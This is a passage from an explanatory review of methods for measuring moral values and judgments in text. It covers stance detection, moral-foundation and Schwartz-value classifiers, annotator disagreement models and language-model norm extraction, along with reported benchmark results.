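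The wording of a statement may not show that it is role-play. Copied out of the debate transcript, the student's sentence would look like a sincere opinion. Researchers therefore need to keep information about the source, such as whether a post comes from a fiction forum or whether a user told a chatbot to play a villain. They should record the character as the holder and note who wrote the lines.

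Skipping this step can greatly change the results. Suppose that 100 news articles about the blockade each quote the same union leader defending it and the same port manager condemning it. Ten columnists give their own views, two in favour and eight against. A program that counts every judgment equally will find 102 in favour and 108 against, an almost even split, because the news articles quote both sides. But only 12 people have expressed a view, and three of them (25%) support the blockade.

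People also quote opinions to reject them. If 500 posts contain the sentence "cheating is fine if nobody finds out", and 300 of them quote it to criticise it, a program that ignores the quotation will count 500 supporters of cheating instead of 200 supporters and 300 critics. Philosophers distinguish between using words, as the supporters do, and mentioning them, as the critics do. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how systems that miss this distinction wrongly flag posts that quote hate speech to argue against it. Teaching models the distinction helps reduce these errors.

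### How well prompted models detect stance in 2026

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 3,006 English texts and 2,584 Chinese conversations. In the conversations, the model had to label the last speaker's view, with the earlier turns as context. The table shows F1 averaged over "for", "against" and "neutral".

| Model | English texts | Chinese conversations |
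|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Jev, built to choose from a fixed list of answers | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on each dataset | 0.80 | 0.61 |

A small fine-tuned model did best on the English texts, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 were far ahead on the conversations. The researchers switched off these two models' step-by-step reasoning and gave them up to 100 and 25 texts at a time, so they might have done even better under other conditions. When a corpus is large, cost may matter more than small differences in accuracy. At the prices recorded for the English test, labelling a million similar texts would cost about $1,300 with GPT-5.6 and $25 with Jev.

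The strongest models rarely confused support with opposition. Of GPT-5.6's 655 errors on the conversations, only 35 swapped "for" and "against". The other 95% involved the neutral label, as did 86% of Claude Sonnet 5's errors. Human annotators of moral content show a similar pattern, so some of the models' errors may be cases where careful readers would also disagree.

All five prompted models did worse when the target was a full claim instead of a noun phrase. GPT-5.6 fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.76 to 0.70. Li and colleagues suggest that claims are harder because they can contain negations or conditions. This is a drawback of using claims such as "blocking the port was wrong" as targets, but a noun phrase would not separate moral disapproval from other opposition. Keeping the claim short should help. Researchers can also test the opposite claim, "blocking the port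 was acceptable", and read the texts for which the two answers conflict.

Older models had serious trouble with indirectly expressed views. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) scored texts on seven sources of difficulty, including whether the text names the target, whether it expresses the view indirectly, and how much background knowledge a reader needs. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Among texts that expressed a stance, accuracy was 76% on the easiest group, 61% on the middle group and 32% on the hardest. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the difficulty scores, so they may partly reflect difficulty for that model in particular, although two other models gave similar scores.

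The models chose "against" too often on easier texts, which would make an action look more controversial than it is, but they tended to choose "none" on the hardest texts. In one set of tweets, GPT-4o-mini labelled 68 of the 87 hardest "against" cases as "none". A count based on such labels would miss much of the condemnation that people only hint at. Niu and Zhang tried more elaborate methods on 187 of the hardest tweets, including worked examples, web encyclopedia searches and debates between several copies of a model. None beat the plain prompt's accuracy of 58%.

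Models can also infer a person's opinion from how they write. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5-large on posts from a debating website. They graded each post with a readability formula based on sentence and word length. They compared how often a model correctly recognised opposition to marijuana in simple posts and in the others, since a fair model would do equally well on both.

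Most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana when the writing was simple than when it was complex. The gap was largest for Mistral, at about 40 percentage points. Falcon showed a weaker effect and Llama none, though Llama often gave a neutral answer when told to choose a side. Dubreuil and colleagues also compared tweets in African American English and standard American English, and found only very small differences. The samples were small and all five models are now outdated, so the marijuana result may not hold for newer ones.

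This kind of bias would distort comparisons between groups. If teenagers write more simply than their parents, a biased model could label the teenagers' posts as more favourable to marijuana even if both groups hold the same views. Researchers can check for this by rewriting a sample of posts in simpler or more complex language, without changing the opinion, and seeing whether the model's labels change.

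## Labelling the moral value at stake

Most projects fill the value field of a judgment record from a fixed list, usually the five moral foundations or Schwartz's values. A text can appeal to several values, so this is a multi-label task, and the program may assign no label, one label or several.

### How a program assigns several labels to one text

A fine-tuned classifier first converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A final layer turns those numbers into one raw score, *z*, for each foundation, and a sigmoid function converts each score into a probability:

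*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The five probabilities do not have to add up to 1, because each foundation is a separate yes-or-no question. During training, the penalty for a predicted probability *p* is −log *p* when the label is present and −log(1 − *p*) when it is absent. The program adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

Here are invented scores for the sentence "They betrayed this town and left the hospital without medicine."

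| Foundation | Raw score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Care | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Authority | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Fairness | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Sanctity | −3.0 | 0.05 |

The classifier assigns the labels loyalty and care at a threshold of 0.5, and adds authority when the threshold is lowered to 0.2. A lower threshold finds more true cases but also produces more false positives, so the same classifier can have very different error rates depending on the threshold the researcher chooses.

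A prompted model receives the list of foundations and answers true or false for each. *MoVa* showed that a model can label better when it answers for all of them in one request. On Reddit comments, GPT-4o-mini's F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43 on authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 on sanctity when it labelled all five foundations in a single request instead of one per request. Adding definitions, worked examples or a request for reasoning did not significantly improve the scores further.

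*MoVa* suggests that the single request helps because foundations tend to occur together, so a model can use its answer on one to help with the next. To test this, the researchers went back to one request per foundation but told the model which of the other four labels it had already assigned. F1 rose by 0.09 to 0.29, about as much as with the single request.

Most of these labels record only that a foundation is relevant, so the program still needs the stance and holder to complete the record.

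### The Twitter and Reddit corpora

Researchers test most moral foundation classifiers on two collections. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) describes one of them, a set of 35,108 tweets also used to train MoralBERT. The tweets cover seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US election, and at least three trained students labelled each tweet. Moral tweets were too rare for purely random sampling, so for each topic the researchers used a program to find the 500 tweets closest in meaning to each of ten moral categories, and added 500 with weak scores. The corpus is useful for training, but its totals do not show how common moral language is on Twitter.

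The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus has 17,886 comments on American politics, French politics and everyday moral life. Its annotators could also choose "thin morality" for a comment that expresses moral concern without a clear foundation. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* counts those comments as having no foundation, so a comment that only calls something wrong gets a zero for all five foundations, the same as a comment with no moral content.

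Agreement was low, especially on sanctity. Kappa for purity, the positive side of sanctity, ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 depending on the tweets' topic. A measure adjusted for rare labels gave 0.76 to 0.98, but mostly because annotators easily agreed that a tweet had nothing to do with purity.

When annotators disagree, researchers must decide which labels count as correct. Hoover and colleagues accepted a label if at least half of a tweet's annotators chose it, while Mformer's developers required only one. This choice can greatly change a model's measured accuracy.

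### One model, two very different miss rates

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5% of the sanctity cases in the Reddit corpus, and concluded that prompted models systematically overlook moral content. Later that year, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) found that the same model missed 7.9% on the same corpus, and concluded that models notice moral content that people miss.

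| | *The Moral Gap* | *Beyond Human Judgment* |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a true case | At least one annotator marked it | An estimate that weighs each annotator's reliability |
| Sanctity cases missed | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| Other comments wrongly flagged | 6.4% | 9.5% |

The main difference is in the first row. The second study used a version of the Dawid-Skene model, which treats the true label as hidden and estimates it from the annotators' answers:

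Pr(*z*ᵢ = *k*) ∝ π*ₖ* × ∏*ⱼ* θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *y*ᵢ*ⱼ*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the true label of text *i*, and π*ₖ* is the share of all texts whose true label is *k*. The term θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *y*ᵢ*ⱼ*) is the probability that annotator *j* gives the answer *y*ᵢ*ⱼ* when the true label is *k*. For each possible true label, the formula multiplies these probabilities across annotators, then scales the results to add up to 1.

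Suppose that 10% of comments involve sanctity, and that three annotators have these invented rates:

| Annotator | Marks sanctity when it is present | Marks sanctity when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 2% |
| Ben | 40% | 5% |
| Carla | 50% | 5% |

If only Ana marks a comment, the calculation is:

- Sanctity present: 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.0180
- Sanctity absent: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0162
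- Probability that it is present: 0.0180 / (0.0180 + 0.0162) = 53%

If only Carla marks it, the two products are 0.0120 and 0.0419, and the probability is 22%. Carla's mark counts for less because she raises more false alarms. The "any annotator" rule would label both comments as sanctity with certainty, and a majority vote would label neither as sanctity.

Nobody knows the annotators' rates in advance, so the program estimates them together with the true labels by finding the combination that best explains all the answers. Skórski and Landowska also built in a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong.

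A rough calculation shows how much the two definitions can differ. *Beyond Human Judgment* estimates that the average human annotator wrongly marks sanctity in 3.7% of comments that lack it. If three annotators erred independently at that rate, at least one of them would wrongly mark about 11% of such comments (1 − 0.963³). The error rates published in *The Moral Gap* imply that about 10% of all its comments counted as sanctity cases. Many of the cases that Claude Sonnet 4 "missed" in *The Moral Gap* may therefore be ones that *Beyond Human Judgment* would treat as a single annotator's mistake.

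The prompts may also have differed. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, the researchers asked in their prompt whether each foundation's values "are expressed in the text", and avoided wording that might encourage more or fewer labels. *The Moral Gap* used a simple prompt and an enhanced one, but does not give their wording. The enhanced prompt raised the share of Reddit comments that Claude Sonnet 4 flagged from about 9% to about 14%, but the model still missed 60.5% of the sanctity cases. A different prompt is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

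However, the 7.9% is probably too low. Skórski and Landowska included the model as one more annotator in the calculation, so its own answers affected the estimated true labels. Suppose that a fourth annotator, the model, marks sanctity in 90% of true cases and 10% of others. When only Carla has marked a comment, a "yes" from the model raises the probability of sanctity from 22% to 72%, and a "no" lowers it to 3%. A comment that the model rejects will therefore rarely count as a miss. Estimating the true labels from the human annotators alone before scoring the model would avoid this problem.

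*Beyond Human Judgment* offers some separate support for its conclusion. A domain expert reviewed a selection of posts in which the models had found far more moral content than the annotators, and agreed with the models in most cases. One of the posts was a comment that called somebody's conduct "immoral and extremely disrespectful", yet no annotator had found moral language in it. The annotators do seem to have missed something. But Claude Sonnet 4 assigned the comment all five foundations, including sanctity on the grounds that it treats a therapist's duty of confidentiality as sacred, which seems to read a lot into an angry remark.

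The models' advantage over people also disappeared on the broader question of whether a Reddit comment had any moral content. Claude Sonnet 4's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on comments with moral content and on comments without it) was 74%, compared with 75% for the average annotator. The other two models did worse.

The first study's miss rates exaggerate its fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier's lead over Claude Sonnet 4. The classifier missed only 13.1% of Reddit sanctity cases, but at a threshold that also flagged 29.3% of the other comments. At a stricter threshold, it missed 43% and had an F1 of 0.44, still ahead of Claude Sonnet 4's 0.33. It had also trained on labels made with the "any annotator" rule, so it could have learned how little evidence was enough for a label.

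### What happens on another platform

A fine-tuned classifier loses much of its advantage when applied to a kind of text it wasn't trained on. *The Moral Gap* compared DeBERTa models trained on each corpus. These are their F1 scores on tweets, alongside those of Claude Sonnet 4 with the simple prompt.

| Foundation | DeBERTa trained on tweets | DeBERTa trained on Reddit comments | Claude Sonnet 4 |
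|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Care | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fairness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Loyalty | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Sanctity | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The classifier's average lead over the prompted model fell from 0.20 to 0.06. In the other direction, from tweets to Reddit, its average F1 fell from 0.58 to 0.49, compared with 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.

These losses occur partly because the frequency of each label changes from topic to topic. Annotators found betrayal in 21% of the Hurricane Sandy tweets but only 1% of those about All Lives Matter, so a threshold that suits one topic will probably be wrong for the other. The moral significance of words changes too. Hoover and colleagues give the example of Freddie Gray, a Black man whose death in police custody led to the Baltimore protests. His name probably has a different moral meaning in tweets supporting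 Black Lives Matter than in tweets using the slogan "All Lives Matter". *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (2023) introduces a tool that can help researchers notice such differences by listing the words a classifier relies on most for each label and topic. Hoover and colleagues recommend labelling some texts from the new topic and training on those together with the existing corpus.

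Another approach gives the classifier more than labels to learn from. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) built CHARM on Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model. They first trained it on the five foundations using tweets, Reddit comments and news, then on a multilingual set of tweets in which annotators had also marked hate speech and highlighted the words behind each moral label. CHARM also receives scores from a lexicon based on a rival theory, morality as cooperation, which divides morality into seven areas such as family, reciprocity and property.

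The table compares CHARM with Mformer, a set of five fine-tuned classifiers, and with the *MoVa* prompt. The scores are AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Texts | CHARM | Mformer | MoVa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Reddit comments | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| News | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
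| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Everyday rules of thumb | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Rules of thumb about chatbot replies | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Short scenarios from psychology | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

CHARM and Mformer were trained on texts from the first three sources, and both beat the prompt on those sources. On the other four, the prompt always beat Mformer and did about as well as CHARM, except on the psychology scenarios, where the prompt did clearly better. Each of those scenarios was written to illustrate one foundation, so they are much tidier than ordinary posts.

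Fu and Rizoiu also removed parts of CHARM to see which mattered. Without the cooperation scores, F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on the debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on the psychology scenarios, a surprisingly large effect for a lexicon. This suggests that word lists can help as one input to a classifier, even though they do badly as a measure on their own.

AUC can make performance look better than it will be in use, because it does not require the researcher to choose a threshold. On the everyday rules of thumb, CHARM scored an AUC of 0.77 but an F1 of only 0.46.

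Fine-tuning on a small number of examples may make a model worse. *MoVa* reports that GPT-4o-mini, when fine-tuned on 50 or 300 labelled texts, often did worse on new kinds of text than with the prompt alone. It improved with 30,000 examples, but the prompt alone still gave the best result in 12 of 20 comparisons.

### Schwartz's values in political texts

Schwartz's values are harder to tell apart than moral foundations because there are more of them and some differ only slightly. The 19-value version separates personal security from societal security, and care for people close to you from concern for everyone. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested three things that might help a model make such distinctions.

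Yeste and Rosso's data consist of about 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. About half of the sentences express no value, and 6% express more than one. They gave each model the sentence alone, the sentence with up to two neighbours on each side, or the full document. In half of the tests they also supplied "moral knowledge", short texts that define the values or explain how to tell similar ones apart. They wrote 58 of these texts, and for each input a program picked the two closest in meaning.

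The table shows F1 averaged over the 19 values. The two DeBERTa models were fine-tuned on the task, and the others were only prompted.

| Model (parameters) | Sentence | Sentence + knowledge | Document | Document + knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base (184 million) | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa large (435 million) | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
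| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion) | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

The full document helped the fine-tuned models but not the prompted ones, which had not been trained to pick out the parts that mattered. Knowledge helped every model a little. Model size made no consistent difference, and the smallest model did best.

To find out why the knowledge helped, Yeste and Rosso replaced the two texts chosen for each sentence with two random ones from the same collection. Gemma lost most or all of its gain, so it had benefited from getting the right text for the sentence. DeBERTa base kept nearly all of its gain (0.027 of 0.030). The same 58 texts had appeared repeatedly in its training, and it seems to have learned the definitions from them regardless of which two came with a given sentence.

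Adding knowledge corrected some labels but introduced errors in others. In one article, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to maintain its standard of living. From the sentence alone, DeBERTa labelled it as caring for others, but with the document and two texts about societal security, it correctly changed the label to societal security. Later in the same article, a commissioner admits that officials must handle irregular arrivals better. Without added knowledge, DeBERTa correctly labelled this sentence as conformity to rules, but the texts about security caused it to add societal security as well. Among the sentences whose labels changed when the model received knowledge, 23% became fully correct and 20% stopped being correct.

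Even the best of these scores is low. Every model scored an F1 below 0.18 on humility, independence of thought, and avoiding upsetting others. The three prompted models date from 2024 and 2025 and received no worked examples, so the results are weak evidence of what today's strongest models could do. *MoVa* reports higher scores on easier material. On short American arguments labelled with Schwartz's values, its prompt reached an average F1 of 0.44, better than a model fine-tuned on similar arguments.

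Yeste and Rosso also merged the original annotators' separate labels for attaining a value and frustrating it. A sentence about a government restoring security therefore gets the same label as one about a government endangering it. Merging them is reasonable for studying which values come up in politics, but a judgment record needs the distinction.

### Is disagreement between annotators an error?

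Both a majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model assume that each text has one correct label, and that anyone who chose differently was wrong. This is true of some disagreements, such as when a tired student misses the word "betrayed" and would correct the label on a second reading.

Other disagreements may reflect the annotators' own moral outlook. Of the 13 students who labelled the tweets, 10 described themselves as liberal to some degree. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for concern with care and harm, but only 1.46 for purity. People who rarely think in terms of purity may be slower to recognise it in what others write. Hoover and colleagues published this information so that researchers could investigate such effects, but did not test for them.

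They told annotators to aim for consistency but to avoid shortcuts that would raise agreement at the expense of their own judgment. They worried that pushing too hard for agreement would hide the natural variation in how people understand moral language.

The Dawid-Skene model can hide a moral value that only a minority of annotators notice. Suppose one religious annotator among ten secular ones notices appeals to purity that the others overlook. Because that person often marks purity when nobody else does, the model estimates a high false positive rate for them and discounts their answers. It also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so if ten people share a blind spot, the model will treat their agreement as ten separate pieces of evidence.

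Asking which value a writer is appealing to is different from asking whether a person was in the wrong. The first question is about the writer, so an annotator's own morality should not affect the answer, though it may affect what they notice. The second asks for the annotator's own judgment, and people who answer differently may simply have different values. Voters on r/AmItheAsshole answer the second question, and their disagreement is part of what researchers want to measure. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* therefore compares language models with the whole distribution of human verdicts on each of 1,618 dilemmas, and finds that models reproduce that distribution only when people largely agree.

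Annotators may disagree about value labels mostly because they are careless or because their outlooks differ. If they are careless, they will often change their answers when they see the same text again, and their answers will not depend on their own values. If their outlooks differ, the same people will keep disagreeing in the same direction. A project can check this by showing each annotator some texts twice and recording a few facts about their views. It should also publish every annotator's labels, so that others can see whether a finding still holds when a label needs a majority vote instead of just one annotator. Any later correction of the totals for classifier error will also depend on which of these rules is used.

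### Values that are not on the list

More basically, a classifier can find only the values in its labelling scheme. Moral foundations theory originally had five foundations, and liberty was not one of them. A program that uses those five might label a complaint about compulsory vaccination as subversion, or give it no label. If a researcher then reports the share of each foundation, the figures will add up to 100% and won't show that anything is missing.

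The choice of scheme affects which values a researcher can find. Morality as cooperation has separate categories for family, heroism and property, while moral foundations theory has no separate foundation for any of them. A villager who condemns a neighbour for moving a boundary stone is probably talking about property, but a classifier limited to the five foundations would have to label the judgment as something like fairness. The categories within a scheme can also overlap. *MoVa* tested its prompt on a standard questionnaire for Schwartz's values. The prompt found more than one value in 17 of the 40 items, although psychologists had written each item to measure a single value.

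Prompted models make it much easier to add a category, because the researcher only has to add a line to the instructions. With liberty added, the *MoVa* prompt reached an F1 of 0.97 on the psychology scenarios. On short rules of thumb, the model assigned liberty to "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships". The annotators had not, but the model's answer looks better.

A researcher still has to think of the missing value first. Researchers can find some candidates by including an "other" label and reading a sample of the texts that receive it or receive no label. They can also run two schemes on the same corpus and read the texts that only one of them labels. Neither method helps much when a text fits an existing label badly but well enough for the program to assign it, as with the boundary stone and fairness. To catch those cases, researchers need a description of the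 reason in words closer to the writer's own.

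## Having a language model write out the norms it finds

In free-text extraction, a model writes each norm as a sentence instead of choosing from a fixed list of values. From a villager's complaint about a moved boundary stone, for example, it could write "it is wrong to move the stones that mark a neighbour's land". People can express the same norm in many ways, so researchers have to decide which sentences mean the same thing before they can count how often each norm appears.

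### Rules of thumb written by people

The best-known collection of norms in this form is *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), which contains 292,000 "rules of thumb" written by crowd workers. Each is a judgment of an action, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". The workers started from 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 32,000 of these came from a Reddit forum for confessions, 30,000 from r/AmItheAsshole, 30,000 from a set of short stories and 12,000 from the advice column Dear Abby.

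For each situation, workers wrote one to five rules, as if they were teaching a five-year-old how to behave. Each rule had to make sense without the situation and be general enough to apply elsewhere. A rule against being selfish was fine, but one about sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother was too specific. The situation "punching a friend who stole from me" led to four rules. Two concern the narrator (it is unacceptable to injure a person, and it is OK to want revenge), and two concern the friend (people should not steal, and it is bad to betray a friend).

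Workers then broke the rules down into 12 parts, of which these are the main ones.

| Part | What the worker records |
|---|---|
| Action | The action that the rule judges |
| Target | The person in the situation who should follow the rule |
| Occurrence | Whether somebody in the situation actually does the action |
| Judgment | How good or bad the action is |
| Agreement | How many people would probably agree |
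| Cultural pressure | How strongly people feel pushed to do the action or avoid it |
| Legality | Whether the action is legal |
| Moral foundations | Which foundations the rule involves |
| Category | Whether the rule concerns morality, social norms or mere advice |

These 365,000 breakdowns outnumber the rules because some rules have labels from several workers. Forbes and colleagues limited the project to English-speaking cultures in North America.

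The format is close to a judgment record, but each rule states what a crowd worker thought when reading a situation, and the source text may not express that judgment at all. The agreement entry is also a worker's guess about public opinion, not a survey result.

The same problem affects models trained on the collection. Forbes and colleagues used one to write rules for 50,000 political headlines. It wrote more rules about care and fairness for headlines from left-leaning outlets and more about loyalty and sanctity for those from right-leaning outlets, but no correlation between political leaning and a moral foundation exceeded 0.05. Many headlines report an event without judging it, so these small differences may reflect each outlet's choice of topics more than its writers' values.

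### From a passage to a counted norm

To find norms that people in the text actually hold, a researcher can use a prompted model in six steps:

1. Ask the model to list each norm in the passage, with its holder and an exact supporting quotation, or to answer "none".
2. Use an ordinary search to confirm that the quotation appears in the passage.
3. Ask a model, preferably a different one, whether the passage shows that this holder accepts this norm.
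4. Merge records that state the same norm, keeping a link to every original.
5. Group related norms into broader themes.
6. Count the holders of each norm.

Here is an invented passage:

"My sister turned up two hours late for dinner without even texting. Dad called it plain rude. I thought he should have just started without her."

A model might return these four records.

| Norm | Holder | Quotation | Result of step 3 |
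|---|---|---|---|
| It is rude to arrive very late for dinner without warning | The father | "Dad called it plain rude" | Keep |
| A host should start dinner if a guest is very late | The writer | "he should have just started without her" | Keep |
| Children should respect their parents | The father | "Dad called it plain rude" | Reject: the passage does not support it |
| People must always be punctual | The writer | "two hours late for dinner" | Reject: much too broad |

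All four quotations are genuine, so step 2 would pass every record. It catches fabricated quotations but not real ones attached to the wrong norm. "Without even texting" suggests that the writer shares the father's view, which could justify a fifth record marked as inferred.

### Norms that nobody in the text holds

*NormSAGE* (Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues, 2022) was an early system with built-in checks. It used GPT-3 to write norms from English and Chinese conversations, mostly television scripts, text messages, phone calls and online videos. The researchers divided the conversations into chunks of five lines and asked GPT-3 for the norms in each chunk. GPT-3 then checked its own output in two ways.

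The first check asked whether the sentence was a correct or acceptable social norm. The program compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to "yes" and "no", and kept the norm if the score was at least 0.7:

correctness = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The second asked whether the conversation entailed the norm, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The program kept norms that scored at least 0.6:

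grounding = (P(entails) + P(contradicts)) / (P(entails) + P(contradicts) + P(irrelevant))

The checks improved the output. For each conversation, human raters chose the method that produced the best norms, and they could choose more than one. They chose GPT-3 alone for 26% of conversations, GPT-3 with both checks for 51%, and GPT-3 with both checks and a prompt that also specified how to structure a norm for 70%. The project produced more than 20,500 distinct norms.

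However, the checks are badly suited to finding out what people value. The first tests whether GPT-3 rates the norm as acceptable. If a character says that wives should obey their husbands, GPT-3 might rate the norm as unacceptable, although a study of that character's views needs to record it. The second check counts a contradiction as support. In a scene from the British sitcom *Citizen Khan*, Mr Khan shouts over a property manager, and the system linked the scene to the norm that it is important to listen to others. That is useful for detecting rude behaviour, but neither man states the norm. For a judgment record, step 3 has to check whether somebody in the passage holds the norm.

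NormSage also produced overgeneralised norms, such as the claim, drawn from *Citizen Khan*, that in Pakistani culture it is not uncommon for a bride and groom to meet for the first time on their wedding day. A sitcom about one family in Britain is poor evidence for a claim about Pakistani culture, and the claim describes a custom without judging it. Fung and colleagues tested such norms by hiding the names of the cultures in contrasting pairs and asking people familiar with both cultures to match each norm to its culture. They were right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But people can easily match stereotypes to cultures too, and the researchers warn that some of the norms may be stereotypical. A safer prompt would tell the model to claim nothing broader than the passage does, for example by attributing a father's remark only to that father.

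GPT-3 was worse at checking the norms it had written than T0pp, a model one-sixteenth of its size. On 100 norms that people had labelled correct or incorrect, GPT-3's correctness score had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.92 for T0pp's. Fung and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 tended to accept the norms because it had written them. T0pp could not give useful explanations for its answers, but filtering out incorrect norms doesn't require explanations.

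### Deciding whether two norms are the same

To remove duplicates, NormSage compares the norms' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning, by measuring the angle between two of them, *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1. If a new norm scores above 0.95 against one already in the collection, the program discards the new one. This removes near-duplicates, but a researcher who wants to know how many people hold a norm has to count them.

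Merging norms by similarity score can also combine opposites. "It is rude to arrive late" and "it is not rude to arrive late" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be very close. If 60 people hold the first view and 40 the second, merging them would count all 100 as agreeing. One safeguard is a contradiction test before merging. Fung and colleagues used such a test to find the contrasting pairs of cultural norms.

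*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares norms more strictly. The system, released in November 2026, trains a small language model to write out the norms that apply to a scenario, then gives those norms to a second model to guide its reply. The norms come from what the first model has learned about a culture, not from a corpus. To score the replies, the researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to decide whether two differently worded sentences express the same norm. Under its written rule, two norms match if they express the same expectation about the same behaviour in the same kind of situation, even if one states what to do and the other what to avoid.

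Here is how the rule would apply to invented norms compared with "it is rude to arrive late without warning".

| Other norm | Same norm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Let people know if you are going to be late | Yes | States the same expectation positively |
| It is fine to arrive late without warning | No | Gives the opposite verdict |
| It is rude to arrive early | No | Same topic, different behaviour |
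| It is a sin to be late for anything | No | Much stronger and broader |

For one set of questions, Zhang and colleagues added that a norm does not match if it presents a custom as an obligation, attributes the custom to a wider culture or includes an invented reason for it. These criteria would also help with overgeneralised norms.

Two annotators checked the norms that GPT-5.6 Luna extracted from 200 replies and its decisions about whether norms matched the reference. The annotators agreed with each other about matches at a kappa of 0.73, and each agreed with the model equally well. One judged that 4.5% of the extracted norms were not in the text, and the other judged that 8.6% were not. The replies were short pieces of advice, so this error rate could well be higher for writing in which norms are only implied.

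The number of norms extracted also varied between runs. When GPT-5.6 Luna scored the same 483 replies twice, it gave the same answer on whether a reply contained the reference norm 93% of the time. It calculated exactly the same share of matching norms only about 60% of the time, since splitting one sentence into two norms is enough to change the share. Counting how many people express a norm at least once is therefore safer than counting every sentence the model writes.

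Comparing all pairs this way would take a lot of computation, because 10,000 norms form about 50 million pairs. A researcher can use embeddings to find likely matches and send only those to the model.

### Stories and the model's own moral vocabulary

A model may also restate what people wrote in the moral terms it uses most. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, show how far those terms can differ from people's. They machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, so that every summary was available in 14 languages. Three readers per story and language wrote down the moral, giving 588 morals. Seven models did the same task, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. Each human moral is a reader's interpretation, which the novelist might reject.

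The morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more similar to an individual reader's than two readers' morals were to each other. They also varied much less across languages than the readers' morals did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of its 14 morals. For a Korean novel, a German reader wrote "Fate takes strange paths", which isn't a norm, while one of GPT-4o's morals praised selfless love and sacrifice.

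Readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to the human ones in every condition of a survey with more than 2,100 comparisons, even though GPT-4o's were less varied. A researcher who chose an extraction method by asking people which output reads best could therefore end up with less varied output.

The experiment provides weaker evidence that cultures differ. Morals written by readers of different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only 0.011, which fell just short of statistical significance. Wu and Piper also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like AI output. This replacement could exaggerate the difference between people and models, but the main similarity results held when they put these morals back.

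They then asked two models to label every moral with Schwartz's ten values. The table shows the share of morals that received no label.

| Labelling model | Morals written by people | Morals written by models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

Both labelling models found a value more often in morals written by models than in those written by people. If a model rewrites people's judgments before labelling them, it may make them seem to fit a value scheme better than they do. The percentages also depend heavily on the labelling model. GPT-4o found no value in more than a third of the human morals, compared with only a twentieth for Gemini. The two ranked the values in a similar order, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the percentages. These models are now outdated, but a researcher can repeat the comparison with any two current ones.

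### Anthropic's studies of Claude

The largest studies of this kind come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their results describe patterns in Claude's replies and do not show what any group of people values.

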